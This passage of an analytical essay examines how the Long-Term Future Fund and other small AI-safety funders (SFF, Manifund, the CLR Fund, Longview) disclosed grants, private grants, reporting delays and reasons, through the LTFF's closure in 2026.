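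The fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants. Most managers worked between three and ten hours a week. If a 600-word writeup takes two hours, explaining all 263 grants would take 526 hours. Nine managers working five hours a week would have needed almost 12 weeks, with no time left to evaluate applications.

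Bergal described her decisions to drop the detailed reports and let grantees opt out as giving up some contribution to "the epistemic commons" (what the wider community knows and can learn from) in order to make more good grants. She still thought these were good trades, though she saw room for disagreement. But many of the donors who had complained wanted reports mainly to check where their money went, and making more good grants doesn't help them do that.

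She also wrote that the managers now discussed grants much less. By default, one manager evaluated an application, and Bergal often gave it a second look. She described the change as one from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". A former manager commented that the lack of time still favored applicants the managers already knew, as Habryka had admitted in 2019. Outside scrutiny would have been more useful than before because fewer colleagues looked at each decision.

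Because it was short of capacity, the LTFF's sister fund, EAIF, also gave payout reports a lower priority and relied on the database for basic information.

### A long table and a few explanations

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which came out in August 2023, finally covered the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, although the top of the page on its website gives $12.6 million.

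Six managers wrote longer explanations of the reasons for 15 grants, or about one grant in 22. These were usually large grants, totaling about $1.6 million and averaging about $107,000, nearly three times the fund's overall average. The other public grants each got a line in a table with the recipient, a short summary, the amount and the month.

The fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), used the same format for another 141 grants, totaling $5,363,105. Its summaries usually came from the grantees' applications, though the managers occasionally changed them. Some barely describe the project, such as the one for a $40,000 grant, which reads only "Project support".

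Longer explanations also make mistakes easier to notice. The August 2023 report lists a grant for work on the regulation of prediction markets at $71,000 in the explanation and $138,000 in the table. It lists a retreat for the winners of a research contest at $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in another. The managers may have mixed up amounts awarded and amounts paid, but they did not explain the differences.

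The managers also published some general rules, at the request of their legal team. For example, they often aimed to pay new grantees about 70 percent of what similar work would earn in industry. A commenter asked why they didn't use academic pay instead, since so many grantees did academic research. With a general rule, donors could debate pay without discussing any one person's income.

Another commenter asked how many people who had received grants to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. A manager said the fund had little data on this because it had made such grants for only a year or two. Someone then pointed to a grant of this kind from early 2019, listed in the fund's April report that year. The manager admitted the mistake and promised to tell the team reviewing past grants.

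### Grants without a name or an entry

The 2023 report gives the number of unreported grants but not the number of anonymized ones, while the 2024 report gives both. The 2023 table has 69 entries with "Anonymous" in place of a name, totaling about $2.06 million.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 327; $12.16 million | 141; $5.36 million |
| Anonymized | 69 (21%); $2.06 million (17%) | 25 (18%); $790,251 (15%) |
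| Unreported | 52 (16%); $1.41 million (12%) | 13 (9%); $529,819 (10%) |
| Either | 121 (37%); $3.47 million (29%) | 38 (27%); $1.32 million (25%) |

These shares assume that the fund's totals include the unreported grants. For the second period they clearly do, because Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed or described 128 grants, which with the 13 unreported ones equals the total of 141. For the first period, the match is not exact. The report's table has about 260 entries, which with the 52 unreported grants makes roughly 313, or 14 fewer than the official total. If that total excluded the unreported grants, the gap would be more than 60.

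The amounts for anonymized grants are less certain. The table in the first report lists what the fund awarded, which can be more than it paid. In the second report, the anonymized grants add up to $1.01 million in awards, above the official figure of $790,251. Measured by awards, anonymized grants made up about 16 percent of the recommended money in both periods.

In late 2021, two recipients had gone unreported, about 6 percent of that period's grants. The unreported share nearly tripled in the first full period under the optional policy, then fell by almost half. The managers did not explain the fall. They had become more selective, accepting 24 percent of the applications they seriously considered, down from 50 percent, but greater selectivity would lower the share only if applicants who wanted privacy had weaker proposals.

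The average unreported grant also grew, from $27,000 in the first period, well below the overall average of $37,000, to $41,000 in the second, slightly above it. Readers could therefore no longer safely assume that the fund kept only its smallest grants private.

Most of the anonymized grants were small too, but the larger ones accounted for most of the money. In the first report, 48 of the 69 were for $30,000 or less, and the other 21 made up about three quarters of the total. The largest was $250,000 for a conference on improving the long-term future. The reason for privacy is much less obvious for a large conference than for a student.

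In the comments on the 2023 report, a reader asked whether the fund should ever insist on publishing a grant. One manager thought some recipients, especially those early in their careers, did not want a small grant to tie them to effective altruism. Another was less sympathetic, because almost all grantees were already part of that community and only wanted to keep the connection from becoming widely known. A few applicants asked for privacy because others could use details of their work to cause harm, but a manager did not want to use these cases as an excuse for the other anonymous grants.

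In the 2024 report, Zhang said he had become slightly more opposed to anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. He found this understandable for each person but bad for the community as a whole. At least one colleague disagreed. Zhang also wrote that about 10 percent of the fund's grants were anonymous, but the actual figure was 18 percent. About 10 percent of grants were unreported.

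### Did private grants go to private funders?

In an EA Funds thread in April 2022, Parikh assured a donor that private grants went to private funders. Another fund manager later wrote in the thread that such grants were "typically" referred to such funders.

The figures contradict this. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF made 52 unreported grants and referred only two applications elsewhere, worth $501,000. Even if both referrals were made for privacy reasons, the fund itself made 96 percent of the private grants and provided 74 percent of the money. In the second period it made 13 unreported grants and referred "at least 2" applications. Bergal wrote in 2023 that 11 percent of the funding the managers had recommended since January 2022 had gone to grants without a public report.

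Parikh may have meant only the cases that made the managers uncomfortable, which the policy did allow them to refer. Or the fund may have covered its unreported grants with money from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45 percent of its funding in 2022, but nobody said so. Confusion seems more likely than concealment, since the managers later published numbers inconsistent with the assurance. Still, a donor who relied on the assurance in 2022 was misinformed and could not have found out for more than a year.

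Parikh had also described unreported grants as very few, but about one in six went unreported in the first period. Commenters had proposed a cap on undisclosed grants in December 2022. Such a cap would have had to be about 12 percent to permit this spending.

After the 2023 figures came out, a fund manager suggested a compromise. Grantees could agree to let the fund show a private writeup to people who had donated more than a certain amount, and completely private grants could come from a separate pool with its own donors. This would have made Parikh's assurance roughly true but required more administration. Small donors would have gained less, because they might not have given enough to see the writeups.

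### Up to 19 months late

The fund published the first report on August 2, 2023, when the oldest grants in it, from January 2022, were up to 19 months old. Half of the grants in the table were at least ten months old. The second report came out on June 12, 2024, when its oldest grants were 13 months old.

A six-month stipend from January 2022 had therefore run out a year before the report appeared. By then it was too late for donors' objections to change the project or the fund's next few decisions, or for other funders to use the report to avoid paying for the same work.

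The database should have shortened the wait, but the fund did not always keep it current. In December 2023, a newcomer to the movement analyzed the database and found very few grants for that year, then delayed publishing because EA Funds wanted to update the records first. EA Funds later raised the 2022 total for its global health fund from $4.8 million to $11 million, which means the database had been missing more than half of that fund's grant money for a year.

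A late report lets managers describe what happened after a grant. Zhang's explanation of a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, begins with his notes from March 2022. He had recommended the grant to keep three strong engineers together and working on useful projects, and he was not relying on the website to succeed. He felt shaky about the decision at first, and later really good about it. By June 2023 he thought the team was doing at least as well as expected, but he was less sure about the grant, because money for such projects had become scarce and $200,000 could have done more elsewhere. A report published soon after the grant would have included only the first of these opinions.

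### Choosing which grants to highlight

For the 2024 report, Zhang wrote up seven grants worth about $360,000, or 7 percent of the money. He chose grants that the managers found interesting and covered a fairly wide range of the fund's work. The manager who had investigated each grant reviewed the text. According to a footnote, the selection was probably not representative of the average grant, and certainly not of the marginal grant (the next one the fund would make if it had more money).

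The warning is necessary because seven good stories are little evidence of how the other 134 grants went. If only 20 of the 141 had gone well, Zhang could still have filled the section with successes. Several of the writeups describe results, including two preprints, a new benchmark for language models and research on interpreting them. None describes a project that failed, so donors can't tell whether failures were rare or were left out because they were less interesting to read about.

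The highlights include criticism. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites for people new to AI safety, received $99,330 even though two of the managers who had looked closely were not convinced. They worried that the group was working on too many projects and that its work might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The grant passed a vote, partly because the fund tended to approve a project if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. Donors can learn from this account how the managers handle disagreement, which they could not learn from the table of grants.

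Zhang also praised research by the fund's grantees on finding interpretable features inside language models. A senior AI safety researcher who read a draft objected that similar work at the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang included the objection in the published version and admitted he lacked the expertise to settle it. The reviewer's anonymity makes the objection harder to weigh, but if Zhang had left it out, donors would have read only the praise.

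One of the seven was an anonymous grant of $17,000 for research on the security of new biotechnology. Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion and checked the reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive about the project and the applicant. Zhang thought it might be the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but he worried about its potential for harm and about having to rely so heavily on his advisers.

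### What an extra donation would buy

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants based on real applications, sorted by how much money the fund would need before it supported them. It wanted to correct a common assumption among donors that their money will pay for a charity's average project, or even its best.

The lead manager on an application scored it from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 as money became scarce. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by score and grouped them by the total budget needed to fund them and everything ranked above them. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional grants.

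| Money raised for six months | A project the fund could now add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year of research on new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | A six-month fellowship advising a US think tank on threats to humanity's survival ($50,000) |
| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year in a new research area for someone whose earlier grant had no substantial results ($85,000) |
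| $10 million | A conference trip to present a paper the managers don't consider very important ($2,000) |

The fund's threshold at the time fell between the second and third rows, so a donor who liked the think tank fellowship but not the translation could reasonably give elsewhere. The list is more useful here than seven highlighted grants, because it includes projects that the managers found only mildly attractive. One donor who had considered leaving because the fund's process was unclear said that this and other recent posts would probably change that.

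The fund acknowledged that managers scored applications precisely only near the threshold, so the order at the top and bottom was rough. It also acknowledged that the descriptions left out most of the information about the applicants, although that information strongly affected the real decisions.

A commenter pointed out that picking applications at random gives a $2,000 trip the same chance of selection as a $169,000 project, although donors care where the money goes. In a group of nine $5,000 grants and one $155,000 grant, a random pick would be a small grant nine times out of ten, even though the large one accounts for 78 percent of the money. The commenter suggested making each grant's chance proportional to its size, and the fund agreed that this made sense.

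Such a list also goes out of date quickly. In November 2023, Zhang described hypothetical grants that the fund had narrowly rejected. Donations then rose and the funding threshold fell, so by June 2024 he was telling donors to read the same list as grants the fund would narrowly accept.

### Borderline cases with invented details

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund tried a third version, describing nine grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. It did not reveal which it had accepted. The amounts ranged from $6,000 for a weekend project on language models to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research.

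These descriptions are much more detailed than the ones from 2023. One applicant had reportedly expanded a volunteer program from 20 people to more than 150, and another had recorded over 50 interviews. But the fund told readers to assume that every proper noun was fictional, and it did not explain how far it had changed the numbers. The description of one book project mentions a well-known university press. The real publisher might have been equally prestigious or much smaller, which could affect how much the book deserves $25,000.

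All nine descriptions also read like good applications, because they describe the plan and the applicant's achievements but not the managers' doubts. A donor therefore cannot see why these were close calls. An experienced applicant with a mediocre plan and a newcomer with an excellent one could both be near the threshold, and a donor might want to fund only one of them.

The nine grants average about $63,000, compared with $38,000 for all grants in the 2024 report. Larger requests may be harder to decide on, or the fund may have picked unusually substantial examples. The fund did not explain how it chose them this time, and outsiders can't check against the real applications because the names are changed.

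Fictional cases show a fund's taste well. They can't show whether the managers favored people they knew, paid twice for the same work or made good predictions, because readers can't follow up on invented projects. They were probably never meant to show these things, and they work best alongside a list of real grants.

### Why funders rarely publish negative judgments

The fictional cases also made it possible to discuss rejections without hurting anyone. In the 2023 post on marginal grants, Zhang listed things that would count against a borderline applicant, including deceit, reckless solo action and rumors not serious enough for the movement's community health team to investigate. None of these would have appeared in a report that named the applicant.

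A funder needs much less evidence to decline a grant than to criticize someone publicly. If there is a one-in-four chance that an applicant for $40,000 seriously misled a former employer, the grant manager can fund the next person on the list instead and lose very little. Publishing the suspicion would harm an innocent person three times out of four. If the manager heard it in confidence, the source might also not speak openly again after it was published.

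Readers can read more into even mild criticism than its author intended. Bergal, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, warned readers of the 2023 report not to treat a rejection or a published reservation as a sign that Open Philanthropy would turn the applicant down. Funders can also get the facts wrong, as Habryka did when he criticized the EA Hotel in 2019.

Managers are more willing to criticize organizations. In the 2023 report, Parikh explained a $72,827 grant for an AI safety workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI company. He had reservations about increasing the company's influence. He also thought Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would free up its money for something less useful. He treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. Conjecture sent him its own review of the workshop in response,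 and he added a link to that review in the report.

This reluctance protects applicants but creates a problem for other funders. In its question session that September, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) directed donors to Zhang's post on adverse selection. Zhang had seen the fund turn down projects that looked good at first, often because of surprising private information. A donor who sees only the proposal may fund a project that better-informed funders have declined. Large funders can call one another, but a small donor usually doesn't know whom to call and may never learn that there were concerns.

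## How other small funders drew the line, 2020 to 2026

The LTFF let each grantee decide how much to disclose. Most other small funders in AI safety set one rule for all grantees, and their rules differ widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the LTFF's backers, publishes names and amounts but rarely its reasons. Manifund, a funding website, publishes proposals before anyone has funded them.

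### The S-Process, step by step

SFF invites evaluators, known as recommenders, to advise wealthy funders on grants to organizations. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The recommenders use a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, a round goes roughly like this:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for an applicant at every level of funding. The value normally falls as the applicant gets more.
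2. An algorithm goes around the recommenders in turn. Each time, it gives a little of that person's share of the budget to whichever applicant the person values most at that point.
3. The recommenders look at the results, vote on what to discuss, and revise their estimates. They repeat this until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder makes similar estimates of how much good it would do to let each recommender direct more money, and can adjust the final amounts.

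For example, suppose two recommenders who disagree each direct $100,000, and the applicants are a lab and a school. The first recommender rates the lab's first dollar at 10 points, with later dollars falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and never rates a dollar to the school above 4. All of the first recommender's money goes to the lab, because even the last dollar is worth about 5 points there. The second recommender thinks the lab is worthless, so all of that recommender's money goes to the school.

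SFF would then announce $100,000 for each, and readers could not tell that one of the two evaluators considered the lab a waste of money. SFF does warn readers that its process favors projects that excite at least one recommender, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

The example also shows why a round can end without any written reasons. The recommenders enter numbers and argue in meetings, and the algorithm turns the numbers into grants. No one person chooses the amount of a grant, so nobody has to defend it.

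SFF could still ask its recommenders to explain their grants. If all 12 recommenders in the 2025 round had written 100 words about each of the 88 entries in the results, they would have written 105,600 words. If only the most enthusiastic recommender had explained each grant, as LTFF managers did in 2019, the total would have been 8,800 words, or an average of about 730 per recommender. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse for SFF than it was for the LTFF.

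### What the 2025 table reveals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations that add up to its stated total of $34.33 million, so SFF did not leave any recipients off the list. The recommendations average about $390,000, roughly ten times the LTFF's average grant, and each has the stated purpose of general support.

The entry for METR, which tests what AI models can do, is fairly typical. The round had a Main Track and two smaller tracks, Freedom (avoiding concentrations of authority) and Fairness (using AI to help disempowered people). METR received $192,000 from the Main Track's recommenders, $265,000 from the Freedom Track's and $15,000 from the Fairness Track's. Another $76,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates.

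The total is $548,000. METR already had $120,000 of it as a Speculation Grant, a quick early award that also guarantees an applicant a place in the round. It could claim the other $428,000 only by raising the same amount from other donors by September 30, 2026. Donors can therefore tell exactly how much grant money a gift to METR would release, but not what the recommenders liked about METR.

SFF had expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. That was about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million each in the Main Track and $0.6 million each in the Fairness Track. SFF notes that recommenders often funded applications outside their own track, but this does not explain why the Freedom Track recommenders had so much more to give. Tallinn probably chose to rely on them more, but readers cannot check this because the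 announcement does not include his estimates.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has become more open about dissent. According to its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), any recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. The funder could still make the grant, but it would not appear on the list. By 2023, SFF was instead marking disputed grants with an asterisk.

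The 2025 table has two marked entries. One is $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, with two asterisks, which means at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. They did not have to say why. Readers can see there was a serious objection and ask the company about it, which they could not do when a veto removed the entry.

### Privacy for evaluators and applicants

At SFF, it is the recommenders who can stay anonymous. In late 2020, only two of the six were named, one of them Habryka. In 2025, nine of the 12 agreed to be named.

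Recommenders may publish their own estimates, in any form, if they conceal the identity of colleagues who want anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. SFF allows this even when it might help someone work out another recommender's numbers, though it asks people not to try. If five of six recommenders published their estimates, for example, a reader could compare them with the final amounts and make a good guess at the sixth.

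One recommender in a $9.6 million round used this freedom to write a very long account, with opinions on many applicants and advice to ask for a lot of money. By default, the value of each extra dollar to an applicant was counted as falling in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. The 500,000th dollar therefore counted as half as useful as the first if an applicant said it could use $1 million, but as almost useless if it asked for $500,000. Applicants could not have learned this from a table of recipients, and those with friends among the recommenders might have heard it anyway.

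The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may show an application to its evaluators and to other funders, but otherwise needs the applicant's permission to share it. An older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, let applicants give reviewers separate permission to reveal the fact that they had applied, the amount they had requested, their scores, and the reviewers' written comments.

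SFF told applicants that some reviewers might look more favorably on those who allowed more disclosure, because outsiders could then check the facts, while other reviewers might sympathize with those who allowed less. Its form gave successful applicants no option to stay off the list of recipients. EA Funds promised individuals that privacy would very rarely affect their chances.

### Prompt lists and little follow-up

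SFF publishes its results early. When it announced the 2025 recommendations, $18.42 million had not yet been paid out, so other funders could take the list into account before the recipients had spent the money. The LTFF's reports often came too late for that. For 2026, SFF planned to announce its main round in September, about five months after the application deadline, and three themed rounds by the end of November.

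The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes much less about what happens after it makes a grant. It says it generally does not track what grantees do next, and it gives feedback only to applicants it has recommended for funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a by-product of the algorithm, may be SFF's most useful publication for other donors. It shows what applicants would have received if the recommenders had had a bigger budget. METR would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $1,210,000 if it had been $15 million larger. SFF could give donors this information about real applicants, whereas the LTFF had to use hypothetical ones.

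Readers can identify some rejections even from this flattering list by comparing it with the main table. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 from the extra $5 million but does not appear in the main table, so it narrowly missed out.

Tallinn also makes grants through a committee that does not take applications. Between two and five anonymous voters approve each grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page. The page lists 28 grants for 2024, worth about $16.6 million. The largest is $4 million for MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal. The list even names the few individuals Tallinn paid directly.

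Public lists can still be uninformative. SFF's announcement for late 2023 included $9.62 million in grants from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose largest funder was Tallinn. Dozens of these grants are listed with a project name and an amount, but with the purpose given as "TBD". In the same round, SFF recommended $564,000 for the LTFF. Readers could trace Tallinn's money to the LTFF, but some of it may then have gone to grants that the LTFF did not report.

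### Asking for money in public

Manifund began its regranting program in 2023. Donors give budgets to regrantors, who know a field well and choose projects in it. Visitors can also fund a proposal directly or talk to its founder first, which Manifund compares to Kickstarter. According to Manifund's *Process for selecting grantees*, applicants can post a proposal themselves or a regrantor can post one for them.

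For every grant, Manifund publishes what the applicant wants to do and what people think of it before the project has any money. Once a regrantor funds the project, Manifund also publishes who made the grant, how much it was and why. It told people with sensitive projects to apply instead to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy, though SFF would have published the recipient's name too.

When someone suggested keeping medical expenses private, a Manifund founder replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private except dangerous technical information. The founder was not very worried about taking such a strong position, because Manifund was one small funder among several. The founder also put the chance of changing course within a year at about 30 percent. In 2025 Manifund was still promoting its public project descriptions and writeups.

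Publicity helps some applicants. After the program's first week, Manifund reported that its proposals had reached the top of the technology site Hacker News and attracted seven new small donors. It also believes that early public comments from two regrantors helped Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raise more from SFF. This is plausible, since SFF's recommenders could read the comments, and SFF recommended $426,000 for Timaeus in late 2023. But Manifund has an interest in claiming that the comments helped, and SFF did not publish its reasons.

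The best example of a small public request is Neuronpedia, a tool for studying what happens inside language models. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, it began as a $2,500 proposal, caught the regrantors' attention, and later became infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Manifund naturally highlights its successes, and most proposals will not turn out this well.

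Another user complained that applicants could not tell from Manifund's site how hard it was to get funded, and that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive. Someone from Manifund agreed about the regrantors but thought the first complaint unfair, because other funders do not show their unfunded applications. Visitors can sort Manifund's proposals by closing date to see which ones get money.

Manifund's public application pages help later applicants but may be uncomfortable for the people who posted them. If a researcher asks the LTFF for $40,000 and gets nothing, only the fund's managers need to know. If the researcher asks on Manifund instead and raises $3,000, a future employer can find the page. It looks like a negative judgment of the researcher, even though nobody wrote any criticism and the regrantors may just have been busy.

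The difference caused practical trouble when Manifund and EA Funds discussed working together. In undated working notes, Manifund listed private grants as an obstacle to processing EA Funds' payments, because making grants public from the start would be a big change for EA Funds' applicants. One idea was to keep the existing application form and post grants on Manifund only after approval. That would have kept rejected applications private but lost the early public comments that Manifund values most.

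Grantees of funders that disclose less can publish their own applications. Open2C, which develops genomics software, reproduces its application word for word on its page *Survival and Flourishing Fund (successful)*. It has also published its successful proposal to the LTFF and to ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The funders did not have to write anything, and future applicants can learn more from these documents than from most grant reports.

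### The CLR Fund's shrinking explanations

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, particularly from advanced AI. Its fund pools donations, and three managers decide by majority vote. The *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, each with the amount, payment date and managers responsible.

Only three of the recipients are anonymous, and their grants total about $68,000. Two grants were for university courses and one was for time to think about a career. CLR says that the three asked it not to publish their details and that the charity making the payment knows who they are. CLR still published the purpose and amount of the grants, which is more than donors could see of an unreported LTFF grant.

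The managers explained all 20 grants paid before 2022 in at least a paragraph each. The University of Michigan, for example, received $251,060 to study how automated agents bargain. The managers described two ways the research might help and admitted that they had disagreed about its merit. Since June 2022, the fund has made 26 grants and published one line about each.

Unlike the LTFF's managers, CLR's cannot point to a growing number of grants, since their fund made about six a year in the first period and seven in the second. Writing a short paragraph on every grant would have taken perhaps one day a year. The managers may have had less time or become warier of publishing opinions about people early in their careers. Several of the old paragraphs, which are still public, express doubts about named students.

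### One evaluator with public and private reports

Longview Philanthropy offered one fund to the public and several others to wealthy donors. The public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, opened in August 2022 for people who wanted to reduce risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reports that 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 per donor. The annual report describes all six grants the fund made that year.

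The fund aimed for work that was both effective and easy to explain. It supported organizations, which had less need for privacy than individuals, but it did not always name them. The summary table in Longview Philanthropy's 2024 report lists $733,000 of emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act in a single entry, "Six EU civil society organisations". That entry accounts for 57 percent of the new grants in the table.

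People giving more than $100,000 could use Longview Philanthropy's private funds instead. Longview reports on these directly to the donors, which it says lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. It directed more than $50 million in 2025, of which the public fund's $1.5 million was about 3 percent.

Longview Philanthropy is closing its public fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million since it opened. In its *Emerging Challenges Fund* notice, Longview says that running such a fund well takes sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by September 30, 2026 will go into a final round late in the year, and Longview plans to publish a last grant report.

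Small donors have few obvious replacements. Giving What We Can reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it approached eight evaluators in this area to see whether it could recommend them. Only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready.

### Who pays and who receives

| Funder | Reasons published | Names published | Opt-out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
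| SFF | None, unless a recommender volunteers them | All recipients in the 2025 total; most recommenders | Recommenders can be anonymous; applicants control other details | Results come out before most of the money |
| Manifund | Regrantor's writeup and public comments | Applicants, recipients and regrantors | None; private projects go elsewhere | None; proposals are public before funding |
| CLR Fund | Paragraphs until 2021, then one line | 43 of 46 recipients | Recipients can ask to be anonymous | No schedule given |
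| Emerging Challenges Fund | Summary of each project and its aims | Most recipients; six grouped on one line in 2024 | No stated rule | Up to about a year |
| Longview's private funds | To donors only | To donors only | Private by default | Not public |

Longview ran two kinds of fund, and comparing them is the best test of whether the source of the money affects how a funder reports its grants. Longview gave thousands of small donors a public report, because it could not practically brief each of them, and gave a few large donors a private one. The comparison is imperfect, since Longview also chose different projects for the private funds, partly because it could keep those projects confidential.

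But a funder with one rich donor can still be open about its grants. Tallinn does not need a public list for himself and could easily keep the names private, but he has a practical reason to publish them. Of the 2025 recommendations, $9.71 million, or 28 percent, depends on organizations finding other donors to match it, and those donors first have to hear about the offer.

Opt-outs have more to do with who receives the money. SFF recommends funding for an individual only if a charity can receive it, so most of its recipients are organizations that already operate in public. The CLR Fund gives mostly to individuals, as the LTFF did, and both allowed anonymity. All three of the CLR Fund's anonymous grants paid for someone's studies or career planning, which people understandably consider private.

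Manifund is an exception to this pattern because it funds individuals and offers them no privacy. It can do this because it doesn't have to serve everyone. If every funder adopted its rule, an applicant with a good reason for privacy would have no suitable funder.

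## The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund and the rules of its successors, 2025 to 2026

The LTFF's June 2024 payout report may well have been its last. Neither of the two announcements that closed the fund in August 2026 mentions a later one or accounts for the grants made after March 2024. The managers did describe borderline cases in disguised form later in 2024, and EA Funds kept using its public grants database.

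In one of these announcements, EA Funds said the LTFF had made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million. The fund's reports up to March 2024 cover roughly 640 grants, which leaves about 180 for its last little over two years. Donors could look up the public grants in the database, but the fund seems to have given them no reasons for those grants beyond the disguised cases.

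The Animal Welfare Fund, another part of EA Funds, posted its recommendations for April to June 2025 on July 21, three weeks after the quarter ended. EA Funds later gave most of the credit for that fund's success to Karolina Sarek, who had taken a full-time role there and hired a team. The credit was for strategy and fundraising, but a full-time team can also help a fund publish its reports on time.

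### The merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism

Effective Ventures was winding down in 2025, so its projects had to move to other legal entities. CEA had run EA Funds until 2020, and the two decided to leave together as one organization called CEA, with a target date of July 1, 2025. They explained that EA Funds had a turnover of at least $10 million and made grants in many countries, but had only two full-time employees. They thought it was most likely to survive inside an organization with its own finance and legal staff.

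The move delayed some grants. CEA stopped processing new recommendations in June and July, and anyone who applied after May 9 had to wait until at least August.

The fund managers still recommended the grants, and CEA reviewed them much as Effective Ventures had. The two organizations admitted that grantmakers inside CEA might favor its interests in ways they could not entirely correct. They said EA Funds would not pay CEA's operating costs but might make grants that overlapped with CEA's own programs. In 2022, a critic had asked for a promise that EA Funds would make no secret grants to its sister projects, but the merger announcement did not include one.

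The announcement also said that Open Philanthropy paid for EA Funds' operations but not for its grants. This weakened Parikh's earlier argument against a public-grants-only option, that other donors' money would cancel out any restriction, because Open Philanthropy had been one of the biggest of those donors. Another donor may have taken its place, though.

EA Funds and CEA hoped to tell the public more about their grants. They also said they would consider renaming a fund if its staff or way of working changed sharply, and that the LTFF was the most likely candidate. A little over a year later, EA Funds closed the LTFF instead of renaming it.

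### Why the managers left

Shortly before the LTFF closed, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, warned that the fund was in a "transitional period" and that its funding might be late. On August 11, 2026, Parikh announced on behalf of EA Funds that he and the other managers were stepping back. He said the reasons he gave were his own and that his colleagues might not share all of them.

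Most of the reasons for closing the fund had little to do with disclosure. Other funders had begun making many small grants in AI safety, which few did in 2017. The managers had other projects they found more valuable. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking gave people the deep knowledge of a field needed to spot good ideas others have overlooked.

His last reason was legal and reputational friction. CEA could easily handle most of what the LTFF funded, but many of the grants that excited Parikh most were legally complex or risked the reputation of CEA and the wider movement. They included grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy. These took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh gradually found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could manage. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff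 for CEA, but he didn't want to make it himself. The new fund can still make such grants, and he understood that CEA was working to make them easier.

Payout reports would not have revealed grant ideas that a manager dropped because the host charity would find them awkward, since there was no recommendation or refusal to report. A donor could have read every late LTFF report and still assumed that the managers were choosing freely. In 2019, by contrast, the managers published their recommendation of a $20,000 grant to an individual, so readers could later learn that CEA had turned it down. Parikh gave no examples, so it is hard to say how many good grants the fund lost because managers dropped ideas, or how much of the reputational risk came from having to list the grants publicly.

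Parikh also explained why EA Funds did not give the LTFF name to a new team. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that newcomers should earn their own reputation. EA Funds' web page *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to the new fund and links to a legacy page for the old one.

### Dividing the last $3.7 million

The managers set aside about $2.8 million, three quarters of the remaining balance, for existing applicants and other projects within the LTFF's scope. The rest, about $0.9 million, went to the new fund as a seed grant. Parikh reasoned that the managers should direct most of the remaining money because donors had trusted them with it.

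Much of the larger share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. Its funders use a version of the S-Process to decide which evaluators' rankings to follow. Lightcone Commons listed the LTFF as contributing about $2 million to its first round, which would leave roughly $800,000 for people applying through the LTFF's normal process.

This put the managers in several roles at once. Habryka helped manage the LTFF, ran the platform that would receive its money and was one of the platform's evaluators. Parikh headed the LTFF and was also an evaluator. He also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which was putting about $2 million of its own into the same round, and was going to advise the new fund that received the seed grant.

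To avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone agreed to waive its usual fees on the LTFF's contribution. The fees are 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for evaluators, so they would have come to $100,000 on $2 million.

A commenter welcomed the fee waiver but was more worried about bias in who gets the money, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating it. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

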